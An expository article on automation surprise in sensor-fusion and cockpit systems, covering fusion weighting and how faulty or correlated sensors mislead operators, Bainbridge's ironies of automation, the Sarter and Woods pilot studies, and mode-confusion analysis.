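# Automation surprise and operator control in AI-managed multi-sensor systems

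## How sensor fusion works and what it leaves for the operator

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is there, where it is and how it moves. Warships, air-defence batteries, air traffic centres and self-driving cars all depend on it because each kind of sensor has gaps. A radar measures range well but does little to identify an object, a camera is generally better at identifying objects than measuring range, and a satellite receiver gives a vehicle its own position but no information about its surroundings. In many of these systems, a human operator supervises the software and can direct or override it. Operators work mainly from the fused picture, a display of tracks, and rarely from the raw sensor data. Each track is the system's running record of one detected object's position, motion and identity.

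Sensor fusion spares operators a great deal of work, but it also puts several layers of calculation between them and what the sensors detect. If one layer fails or starts to follow different rules, the display may look much as it did before. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term automation surprise for cases where a system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Many of the surprises in multi-sensor systems begin in the ordinary steps that software follows to turn detections into tracks.

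### From detections to tracks

A detection is a single report from a sensor, such as a radar echo at some range and bearing. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, explains that such reports are not enough by themselves because they contain errors and are often partial. A satellite receiver, for example, gives a vehicle's position but not its heading. Software compensates for these gaps and errors with a model of how the object moves. Li gives the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. With no other information, one can only guess where it is now. If it is an aeroplane, it is somewhere in east Asia, and if it has flown west for the whole hour, it is near Wuhan. Tracking software makes this kind of prediction for every track and then compares it with the next detections.

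For this comparison, the software must decide which detection belongs to which track. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook. The software draws a gate around each predicted position and considers only the detections inside it for that track. The gate is an ellipse whose size depends on the uncertainty of the prediction and of the sensor. The software picks the single best match when the scene is clear, but keeps several weighted possibilities when objects are close together. Detections that fit no track may start a new one, and the software deletes tracks that have gone too long without support. It must also update each track as of the time of measurement rather than arrival, because a delayed report would otherwise put a fast aircraft where it no longer is. Matching errors can make one aircraft appear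 as two tracks or swap the identities of two aircraft that cross.

The system uses a different sort of evidence to judge identity. An aircraft can show that it is friendly by answering a radio query with its IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment. The system also considers speed, height and route, and newer systems add the output of a neural network that classifies images. A missing IFF reply is ambiguous, since a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken or switched off. Gammelli and colleagues stress that neural networks' confidence scores often do not match their real error rates, so designers have to recalibrate the scores before fusing them with other evidence. The operator's display reduces most of this evidence to one symbol and perhaps a colour.

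Software can then use the tracks for sensor management, which means choosing where and when each sensor looks and which settings it uses. For instance, the software may point a sensor next at the track with the largest uncertainty. Under that rule, a track whose stated uncertainty is wrongly small gets few of the new measurements that might correct it.

### Weighting by stated precision

At the centre of the process is a weighted average. Suppose that sensors A and B measure the same distance, that neither reads systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent. The variance of a sensor is its average squared error, so a small variance means a precise sensor. The fused value and its variance are

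$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_A/\sigma_A^2 + x_B/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}.$$

Fusion weights each reading in proportion to its precision, the reciprocal of its variance. Under the assumptions just given, no other weighted average has a smaller variance. The fused variance is always lower than either input variance, a result that Gammelli and colleagues ask their students to prove. For example, fusing two independent sensors of variance 4 gives a variance of 2.

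Suppose sensor B now develops a fault. Sensor A reads 100 with variance 4. Sensor B reads 120, and the software still uses its variance from before the fault, which is 1. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the fused value is (25 + 120)/1.25 = 116, and its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the true distance is 100, the estimate is wrong by 16 units, about 18 times its stated standard deviation. Yet the display shows a tighter track than either sensor could have produced alone. The fused variance would still be 0.8 if sensor B read 101 or 500, because the formula for the variance does not include the readings.

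A gate would catch this fault. If both stated variances were right, the difference between the readings would have a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a difference of 20 is almost nine standard deviations. Which sensor the gate rejects depends on the track's history. If the software has built the track on sensor B, the gate discards the healthy sensor A, and the operator sees a steady track at 120. A smaller fault gets through regardless of that history. If B read 104, the gap would be 1.8 standard deviations, which most gates would admit. The fused value would be 103.2, again with a variance of 0.8. It would be wrong by about three and a half stated standard deviations, and no alarm would have picked up the disagreement.

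Designers can partly remedy this by having the filter estimate a sensor's error along with its other unknowns. In an exercise by Gammelli and colleagues, a car carries an accelerometer, a laser rangefinder and a satellite receiver with a constant error. Students first see how the error affects the position estimate, then have the filter estimate the error too. This can work well, but someone has to foresee that kind of fault, and another sensor has to provide a position that reveals the error.

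### Errors that sensors share

Assuming that sensor errors are independent can make a combined estimate look more precise than it is, even when every sensor works. Suppose two sensors each have an error variance of 4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both measure through the same rain or rely on the same clock. The variance of their average is (4 + 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 4)/4 = 3.6, but software that assumes independence calculates 2. If the errors are normally distributed, a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time then contains it about 86% of the time. Adding sensors with the same variance and correlation widens the gap. With ten, the calculated variance is 0.4 but the actual variance is 3.28, and the 95% range contains the true value only about half the time.

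Networks of platforms share errors in less obvious ways. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a paper on drones that track objects at sea, lists shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations, identical motion models and relayed information as causes. Relaying is the easiest to overlook. If one drone sends its track to a second, and the second merges it with its own and sends the result back, the first drone counts its original measurement twice.

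*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) uses simulated data to isolate the effect of errors shared between tracks. The test holds the uncertainty of each local track fixed and raises only the part of the error that the tracks share, with ten runs of 500 samples at each level. As the correlation rises, fusion that assumes independence becomes steadily more overconfident, while a reference method given the true correlation stays close to its nominal accuracy. The simulation demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how strong the correlations are in a working system.

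Engineers who do not know the correlation can use a cautious rule, covariance intersection. It replaces the sum of the precisions with a weighted mean of them:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\omega}{\sigma_A^2} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_B^2}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1.$$

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which two estimates each have variance 1. Ordinary fusion gives a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1, with no gain in precision. If the sensors are independent, covariance intersection therefore gives up precision that ordinary fusion would gain. It also doesn't protect against a wrong stated variance. For the faulty pair above, a version that chooses ω to minimize the fused variance gives sensor B all the weight and reports 120 with variance 1.

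### What the fused picture saves and what it leaves out

Operators still have good reasons to want fusion. Without it they would have to watch a display for each sensor, work out which blips on different screens belong to the same aircraft, discard the duplicates and average conflicting positions in their heads. People do this slowly, and they do it badly under pressure. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where hundreds of alarms went off within a short time and the operators coped by pursuing a few wrong hypotheses and ignoring what did not fit. The accident also shows what can happen when a reading is missing. A relief valve had stuck open with nothing on the panel to indicate it, and no instrument measured the coolant level in the core, so the operators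 inferred the level incorrectly from another gauge.

A fused picture can reproduce that second problem in a control room with plenty of sensors. Averaging hides disagreement between sources. A track that the software has only predicted for the last twenty seconds may carry the same symbol as one that a radar has just confirmed. When a source drops out, the remaining ones keep the track going, as designed, and the operator may have no cue that the picture now rests on a single sensor. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) argues more generally that filtering and outlier rejection shape the state an AI system acts on, and may affect its behaviour as much as the decision that follows. Schrills and Franke state that their model is a conceptual proposal that still awaits testing, but the worked example above is a small instance of what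 they describe.

Deciding how much detail to put back is a design problem. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results from military personnel who matched missiles to missions with two displays. One showed detailed, lightly filtered data, and the other showed a graphical summary backed by a search algorithm. Users generally found that the detailed display took too much work and that the summary had too little detail to understand the problem fully. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* proposes a compromise for operators who read fused tracks, in which the track itself shows uncertainty and the age of the data, and the operator can open the underlying sensor view with one action. This increases transparency, which is the extent to which the system shows its state, its reasons and what it will do next. It does not help when the variance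 is wrong, because the uncertainty on the display, such as 0.8 around 116, is then wrong too.

A system's settings can mislead operators, just as its data can. A mode is a state in which the system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. For example, a radar might sweep the whole sky in one mode and concentrate on a few chosen tracks in another. An empty patch on the screen is evidence of empty sky in the first mode, but very weak evidence in the second. If the radar switches by itself when the number of tracks passes a limit, it has made an indirect mode change, which follows from sensed conditions or internal logic without an immediately preceding command. An operator who still takes the empty patch for empty sky is experiencing mode confusion, which means believing that the system is in one mode when it is in another, or misunderstanding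 what the mode does. The automation surprise comes when something exposes the confusion, such as an aircraft appearing at close range, and mode confusion can last for hours before that happens. These terms come largely from research on airline cockpits.

### Supervisory control and the stages of automation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human-factors design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. The human usually stays but does a different job, which Cummings and colleagues call supervisory control. From time to time, the operator gives a computer commands and receives feedback from it, while the computer handles the sensors and the machinery. In a multi-sensor system, nearly all of this feedback passes through the fused picture.

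Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked automation on a single ten-level scale from manual to automatic. At one level the software proposes an action and waits for approval; a little higher, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that designers need to ask which functions they are automating as well as how far, because automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. They divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action.

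Software that manages sensors automates the first stage. Fusion belongs to the second, where Cummings and colleagues also place it, and it can be almost fully automated even in a system whose designers correctly say that it leaves every decision to a human. An operator who must approve each action, but who knows the situation only through the fused picture, has full authority over the last two stages and little means of checking the first two. If the picture wrongly shows an object at 116, thinking carefully about what to do with that object will not reveal the error.

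One proposal is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels, at which an operator and a computer share a dynamic control task, as a way to keep people involved and make it easier for them to take over again when they have to. Fusion leaves little room for this because nobody can usefully average several hundred detections a second by hand. The operator has to do other work, such as resolving doubtful identities or choosing which sources to exclude.

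### Bainbridge's argument and over-reliance

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation leaves for the operator. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Yet designers also make errors, and they leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

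Her first point about taking over is that manual control skills fade without use. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while novices overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice, and will have to take over when something is wrong and the task is harder than usual. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who controlled plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over from an automatic system in seconds has to act on minimal information. With a fused picture, the operator may know where every track is but not which tracks have been unstable, which sensor has been intermittent, or what the software has been discarding.

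She is no more optimistic about monitoring. She cites vigilance research which found that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Monitoring also poses a logical problem, because designers install a computer to take more factors into account, faster, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. At best the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, and a smooth, high-confidence track at 116 does look acceptable.

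Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore rejected gradual loss of performance as a design goal and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously." Present-day robotics texts often recommend the reverse. Gammelli and colleagues want fusion to degrade gracefully in rain or fog by giving a weakened sensor a larger variance and so less weight. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since software can maintain a track and still alert the operator clearly that it has lost a sensor. But designers have to add that alert deliberately, because a tracker that copes well with a lost sensor otherwise shows little sign of the loss.

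Her argument has limits as an account of multi-sensor work. The half-hour figure applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, not to a busy air picture. The paper is also an analysis with examples and does not measure how often operators fail to take over. Its claims about lost skill and missing context apply more directly, because they depend on what the operator no longer does, regardless of how busy the display is.

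Later researchers named two forms of over-reliance. Complacency is insufficient checking of automation that has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than other evidence, so that people follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Schrills and Franke note that complacency and the difficulty of re-entering the task, both familiar from older automation, reappear with intelligent systems. Some reliance is reasonable, however, because checking adds work. Bainbridge mentions an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An operator who compared every track with the raw data would lose the benefit of fusion. It is hard to know which few tracks to check, because the stated uncertainty,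 which should guide that choice, is sometimes wrong.

### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator. Researchers most often measure it with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and other factors after a session. They can also give people a secondary task. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, forty people directed simulated air traffic while watching a set of gauges, and their performance on the gauges served as an objective measure of how much capacity the main task left them. Physiological signals such as heart rate can be recorded continuously, but Cummings and colleagues caution that these are noisy and differ greatly between people.

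Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests it directly. The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. Cummings and colleagues report concerns that the interruptions may disturb the task and that people who expect questions may behave differently. Self-ratings avoid the interruption, but they measure how people judge their own awareness more than what they know. An operator who misunderstands the situation but has no reason to doubt their understanding will rate their awareness highly. Performance in a scenario can be used to measure awareness only when it depends on awareness, and with good automation it often does not.

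When experimenters use SAGAT with a fused picture, they have to score answers against the true state of the simulated world. If they score against the display, a participant who reports the object at 116 gets full marks even if the display is wrong. Some of the questions also have to cover the system, including which sensors are contributing, how old the data are, and what mode is active.

Too much work does harm operators' performance. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2004) in which operators supervised missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were both markedly lower with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings and colleagues place such findings on a curve on which performance is best at a moderate workload and worse at either extreme. A fall in workload is therefore a gain if the operator was overloaded, but if the workload was already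 moderate, it may mean that the operator has stopped following events. The workload rating alone does not show which has happened, because an operator who has stopped checking the tracks will also report an easy session.

For this reason, neither a low workload score nor fast target handling shows that an operator could take over. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* suggests six operator-centred indicators, including the time to acknowledge an alert and the time to verify a target, but none covers how long an operator takes to notice that a source has failed. To measure that, an experimenter has to introduce a fault without warning, preferably after a long period without faults, and record when the operators notice it and whether they respond correctly.

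## Airline cockpits: the studies that defined automation surprise

By the late 1980s, many new airliners had a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from shortly after takeoff to landing. Pilots could type in a whole route on a keyboard unit, with altitudes and speeds along the way, and the system would fly it without further commands. When air traffic control changed the plan, pilots could use knobs on a separate panel to set a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and press a button to select the mode for reaching it. Short text labels on the main flight display showed which modes were active.

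On the Boeing 737-300, this arrangement gave pilots at least five ways of changing altitude, and they had to know how each would fly the aircraft. The system could also switch modes by itself when the aircraft reached a target or to keep it within safe limits. Pilots therefore had to keep track of both the software and the aircraft. Much of what researchers know about automation surprise comes from studies of how well pilots did this.

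### What pilots reported

The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987, and about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tried to find out what the surprises were. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. About two-thirds of these agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply, and the response rate was low, so the percentages are a rough guide at best and the incidents the pilots described are more informative.

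The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, the set of modes that plans and flies climbs and descents. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not see how the computer worked out its path, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did. Nine more concerned descents that did not begin. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they did so without changing the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level, although the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the vertical navigation mode were all on. By the time they worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the system flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The steep descent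 set off an alert at air traffic control.

Another 28 reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most involved vertical speed mode, in which the pilot sets a rate of climb or descent and the autopilot holds it. If that rate takes the airspeed out of its target range, the system switches to level change mode, which protects the airspeed. The aircraft may then climb or descend at a very different rate. This is an indirect mode change, as defined in the previous section. Pilots said the cockpit displays made such changes hard to follow.

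Another 54 reports were about entries the computer rejected. The airline was flying with three slightly different versions of the software, and a format that worked in one version could fail in another. The error message did not help pilots find the right format, and the pilots were often short of time.

Sarter also watched ten crews in 15 training sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. In the early sessions, they had trouble finding the right page or typing data in the right format. By the later ones, they had mostly mastered this but still struggled to exit some modes, track uncommanded mode changes and picture the descent the computer had planned. Pilots who could describe how the automatic throttle behaved in a normal takeoff had difficulty working out what it would do in an aborted one.

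### Twenty pilots in a simulator

For their experiment, Sarter and Woods designed a flight around the troublesome situations identified in the survey and in training. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults and recorded what the pilot did. The experimenters tested the pilots with tasks and failures during the flight, and with questions asked in quiet moments without stopping the simulator.

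Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. The pilots as a group did much worse in less common situations.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left out the disconnection |
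| Predicting the mode labels during takeoff | One label shows that the system is setting takeoff thrust, another that the pilot can now move the levers | 15 of 20 did not name both |
| Climbing too steeply in vertical speed mode | The system switches to level change to protect the airspeed | 11 of 20 could not give the correct answer |
| Starting an automatic approach | The pilot must first select a lower altitude on the panel | 8 of 20 did not, and the aircraft did not descend |
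| Leaving approach mode after it has locked on to the runway signals | Three methods work, and pressing the approach button again does not | 7 of 20 knew no method, and 7 mixed working methods with ones that fail |
| Expecting the go-around mode during landing | It becomes available below 2,000 feet | 15 of 20 did not know the altitude |

Mistakes in the aborted takeoff have the most obvious consequences. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots and starts to brake without disconnecting the throttle, the engines may return to takeoff power. When the experimenters asked directly about disconnecting it, three of the 16 pilots who had left out this step realized what they had missed, so they knew the rule but had not applied it. One of the four pilots who answered correctly thought disconnecting was simply standard procedure and could not say what it was for. The experimenters only asked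 pilots to describe the procedure, just before the takeoff run, so no pilot aborted a takeoff. Two pilots said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked.

The test closest to a sensor failure came during the landing. At about 3,000 feet, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars disappeared from the main display, and nothing replaced them. The experimenters observed that some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, but did not time them. About 54% could say what the loss meant for the aircraft, and 15% knew how the effect would differ below 1,500 feet. These percentages fit a group of 13 better than one of 20, so some pilots probably did not take this test. Even so, the result matters for fused pictures, where the loss of a source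 may also show up only as something missing.

Experience helped in some ways. At least once, five of the six trainees entered a new target and then forgot to switch on a mode that would pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The experienced pilots also chose modes to suit the situation. But they had learned to rely on a few familiar methods, which kept them away from the parts of the system they did not understand. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that this leads pilots to overestimate their understanding, which would make surveys understate the problem.

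The experiment shows that pilots can do their everyday work competently with an incomplete understanding of the system, and that they and their airline may not discover the gaps until something unusual happens. It cannot show how often pilots make the errors it recorded in service, because it used 20 volunteers, one type of aircraft and a flight designed to provoke mistakes.

### From a wrong belief to a surprise

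Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on their own studies from 1992 to 1997 and on incident reports to describe how a surprise develops. It starts when the pilot misjudges the state of the system. The pilot may give an instruction that suits one mode while the system is in another, or may not notice that the system has changed mode indirectly. The pilot is then wrong about what the system is doing and what it will do next, and further instructions based on that mistaken belief can widen the gap. The aircraft may still do what the pilot expects for a while, because two modes can produce the same flight path for minutes at a time.

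The surprise comes when the aircraft departs from the path the crew expected, for example by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that show the state of the automation. This leaves them less time to recover, even though a mode label may have shown the right information for ten minutes.

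In 1990 an Indian Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after entering a mode called open descent. In this mode, the engines go to idle, the aircraft pitches down to keep its speed, and the system ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. According to Sarter and Woods, the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target altitude, so the system had entered a phase in which it acquires that altitude. If a pilot selects a lower altitude during that phase, the aircraft enters open descent. Pilots could also enter the mode by pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, or by pulling the speed knob in a certain other mode. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods inferred from the pilot's actions that he did not know about the phase change.

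The crash also shows how mode errors have changed. On a simple device such as an early word processor, a mode error does no harm until the user presses a key. An airliner can keep following an earlier instruction for a long time, so a pilot who has lost track of the mode can get into trouble by doing nothing.

Woods and Sarter conclude that surprise is most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator has gaps in understanding how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. In their simulator results, the switch out of vertical speed mode meets all three conditions. It needs no command, 11 of 20 pilots could not predict it, and its only sign is a small change of text. The conditions also reinforce one another. If pilots rarely see why the system did something, they have little chance to correct their understanding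 of it, so experience alone may not close the gaps.

Not every surprise needs all three conditions. The pilots who set a target but forgot to switch on a mode were surprised when the aircraft did nothing, even though the system had not acted on its own. The researchers did not measure how often surprises occur with one, two or three of the conditions present. Their evidence is a pattern across surveys, simulators and accidents.

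Woods and Sarter distinguish between available data, which appear somewhere in the cockpit, and observable data, whose meaning an operator can get without much work, even when looking for something else. The mode labels are available but not observable. As one pilot put it, "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." The same distinction applies when automation compensates for a fault, a problem Bainbridge had warned about in process plants. An autopilot can hold the wings level as ice builds up on one side, without showing that it is compensating, until it reaches its limit and the pilot has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control.

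### Finding mode confusion by calculation

Simulator studies can reveal only the confusions that the experimenters thought to test. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to look for confusions in the design itself, and the computer scientist John Rushby developed another version. In both, an analyst draws one state diagram of the machine and another of what the user believes about it, then runs them side by side to see whether the user's predictions can go wrong.

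Write $s$ for the machine's state and $b$ for the user's belief. When an event $e$ occurs, such as a button press or a speed reaching a threshold, both move to their next state:

$$(s, b) \rightarrow (\delta(s,e),\ \gamma(b,e)).$$

Here $\delta$ contains the machine's actual rules and $\gamma$ the rules the user has in mind. If the user does not know that an event matters, $\gamma$ leaves the belief unchanged. A program starts from a pair in which the belief matches the machine's state and tries every event, then does the same from each new pair until it finds no new pairs. It flags any pair in which the user's prediction differs from what the machine will do. With $n$ machine states and $m$ beliefs there are at most $nm$ pairs, so the search is quick when both diagrams are small.

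*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a simple example involving a car's cruise control. Degani was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had no light to show it. He took his foot off the accelerator on the exit ramp, expecting the car to coast down to a low speed for the turn. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was empty.

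This short version of the analysis leaves out the brake and the other buttons, and assumes that the driver presses the set button only once. The machine has three states. In standby, the cruise control is on but has no set speed. When active, it holds the set speed. When overridden, it is still engaged, but the driver is going faster by pressing the accelerator. The driver's diagram has only two states, because the driver either has forgotten about the cruise control or thinks that pressing the accelerator cancels it.

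| Event | Machine | Driver's belief | Driver expects | Car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches the cruise control on | Standby | Manual | Speed follows the pedal | Speed follows the pedal |
| Driver presses the set button at 40 mph | Active | Cruising | Holds 40 mph | Holds 40 mph |
| Driver accelerates to 60 mph | Overridden | Manual | Speed follows the pedal | Speed follows the pedal |
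| Driver lifts foot, and the car slows to 40 mph | Active | Manual | Keeps slowing | Holds 40 mph |

The search reaches four of the six possible pairs, and the driver's prediction is wrong in the last. The confusion begins one row earlier, when the machine is overridden but the driver believes it is under manual control. The car behaves the same way in both modes, so the driver has no reason to suspect anything. In this incident, that stage lasted ten miles. The last row is also the system's only automatic transition, since the driver's actions cause all the others.

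Andre and Degani argue that training is not enough, even though a driver whose diagram included the overridden state would make the correct prediction. They require that users be able to tell the machine's state from the display, without remembering what happened earlier. In standby and when overridden, the switch is in the same position and the car responds to the pedal in the same way, but lifting the foot has different results. Even a driver who understands the machine perfectly cannot tell which will happen without remembering whether they pressed the set button. A light that comes on whenever the cruise control is engaged would distinguish the two states. So would a design in which pressing the accelerator cancels the set speed, though drivers would then have to set it again after overtaking.

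The comparison can also reveal transitions that exist in only one of the two diagrams. Six pilots in the Sarter and Woods experiment thought that pressing the approach button a second time would switch the approach mode off, a transition the machine did not have. Conversely, many pilots' diagrams lacked the machine's switch from vertical speed to level change.

Rushby carried out the search with a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a design. He applied it to an altitude overshoot on an MD-88 airliner, in which the crew changed the rate of climb while the autopilot was already levelling off and so cancelled the level-off without realizing it. An aircraft designer could run such a check before anyone builds a simulator. But the result depends on the user's diagram, which an analyst has to draw from manuals, training material or interviews, and pilots do not all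 share one diagram. The method also shows only that a confusion can happen, not how often.

Systems that learn their behaviour from data are harder to analyse in this way. The number of possible inputs is only part of the difficulty. A car's speed also varies continuously, but the designers of a cruise control divide that range at a few thresholds and write them down. A neural network that classifies objects in camera images has no such list. Its training produces millions of numerical weights that together determine where its output changes from one class to another, so nobody can write out $\delta$ in a form short enough to compare with an operator's beliefs.

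An analyst could build an approximate diagram by querying the network many times, but if a search then finds no confusion, that result holds only for the approximation. The method remains useful for the ordinary software around the network, such as the rules for when a classification starts a new track or when the system may act without approval. It can also treat the network's output as an event that may occur at any time. The search then covers every sequence of classifications, including many that would never occur, and may flag more confusions than anyone could investigate.

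### How often surprises happen

Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots about their normal flights. The pilots reported about three automation surprises a year each. Fewer than 10% of the cases the researchers reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

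These figures are consistent with the simulator results. Sarter and Woods put their pilots in situations that rarely occur in service, so a pilot may fly for years before meeting one that exposes a gap in knowledge. The survey also includes only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered. It leaves out cases where a crew misreads a mode but changes it for some other reason before the aircraft does anything odd.

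It is less clear what pilots learn from experience. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain surprises in which the automation had worked as designed, and 178 gave usable answers. Each pilot saw three of the five scenarios. In the easiest, the aircraft flew through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway because it had approached the beam at too sharp an angle, and 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. The figure was 48% for a scenario in which the pilot selected a new heading straight after takeoff and the aircraft did not turn, because the system does not accept a turn below a certain altitude. Most aircraft do not display that altitude. The figure fell to 29% for a late change of runway and 21% for a descent that missed its altitude restrictions.

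The captains in the sample had more than four times as many flying hours as the first officers, but hours made no significant difference to the explanations. Experienced pilots may have fewer surprises because they recognize and avoid the situations that cause them, which doesn't require knowing why the surprises occur. Mauro and colleagues point out that a pilot who flew into the beam too sharply by hand would also overshoot it, so pilots can use their knowledge of manual flying to explain what the autopilot did. The harder scenarios depend on calculations that have no counterpart in manual flight, and much of sensor fusion has no manual counterpart either.

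Automation also affects what pilots pay attention to. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator at two levels of automation and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as designers would hope. But when the flight was going to plan, they also reported more thoughts unrelated to flying. Until a mode confusion affects the aircraft, the flight appears to be going to plan, so pilots' attention may drift when checking the mode would help most.

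The aviation industry has long known about these problems. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) recalled that in the late 1990s a committee of the US airlines' trade association called for near-term action to prevent common mode errors. In 2013 a joint working group of regulators and industry was still studying how crews manage the flight path with modern automation, and its report, FAA (2013), contains 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

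### Is a surprise a failure to monitor?

Researchers disagree about what kind of event an automation surprise is, and the answer affects what airlines and manufacturers should do about it. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used a field study to compare two models. The first describes the individual pilot's thinking and measures it against a norm. In this model, the display shows the mode, a competent pilot compares it with what he or she intended, and a surprise means that the pilot checked carelessly or not at all. An airline that accepts this model will train its crews to monitor better and call out each mode change.

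In the second model, which is about sense-making, people always work from a provisional explanation of what is going on and keep to it until something contradicts it. A surprise is the ordinary point when a pilot finds that the explanation needs changing, and the useful question is why the contradiction took so long to appear. The model focuses on the equipment and on what the crew and the displays together make it possible to know. De Boer and Dekker concluded that this model fitted their data well.

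The earlier experiments give it some support. The pilots who missed the loss of the glideslope signal were already looking at the right display, so telling them to look there would not have helped. The 16 who left out the throttle disconnection either lacked a fact or did not think of it in time, and watching the display would not have supplied it. Woods and Sarter add that instructions to watch the labels more closely, or to call out changes, generally do not redirect attention in a changing situation. They also warn about hindsight. After an accident, a reviewer knows which of the hundreds of available readings mattered and finds it hard to believe that a crew could have missed it.

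Monitoring still matters, because the labels showed the correct mode and pilots who read them at the right moment could avoid a surprise. The experienced pilots forgot modes less often, which suggests that individual skill matters too. The sense-making model also has a weakness, because almost any sequence of events can be retold afterwards as a reasonable person revising a reasonable belief. Surveys that ask pilots to remember their surprises are poorly suited to settling this. A stronger test would give similar pilots the same indirect mode change with different displays. If pilots with a better display noticed the change sooner without extra training, poor monitoring could not be the whole explanation.

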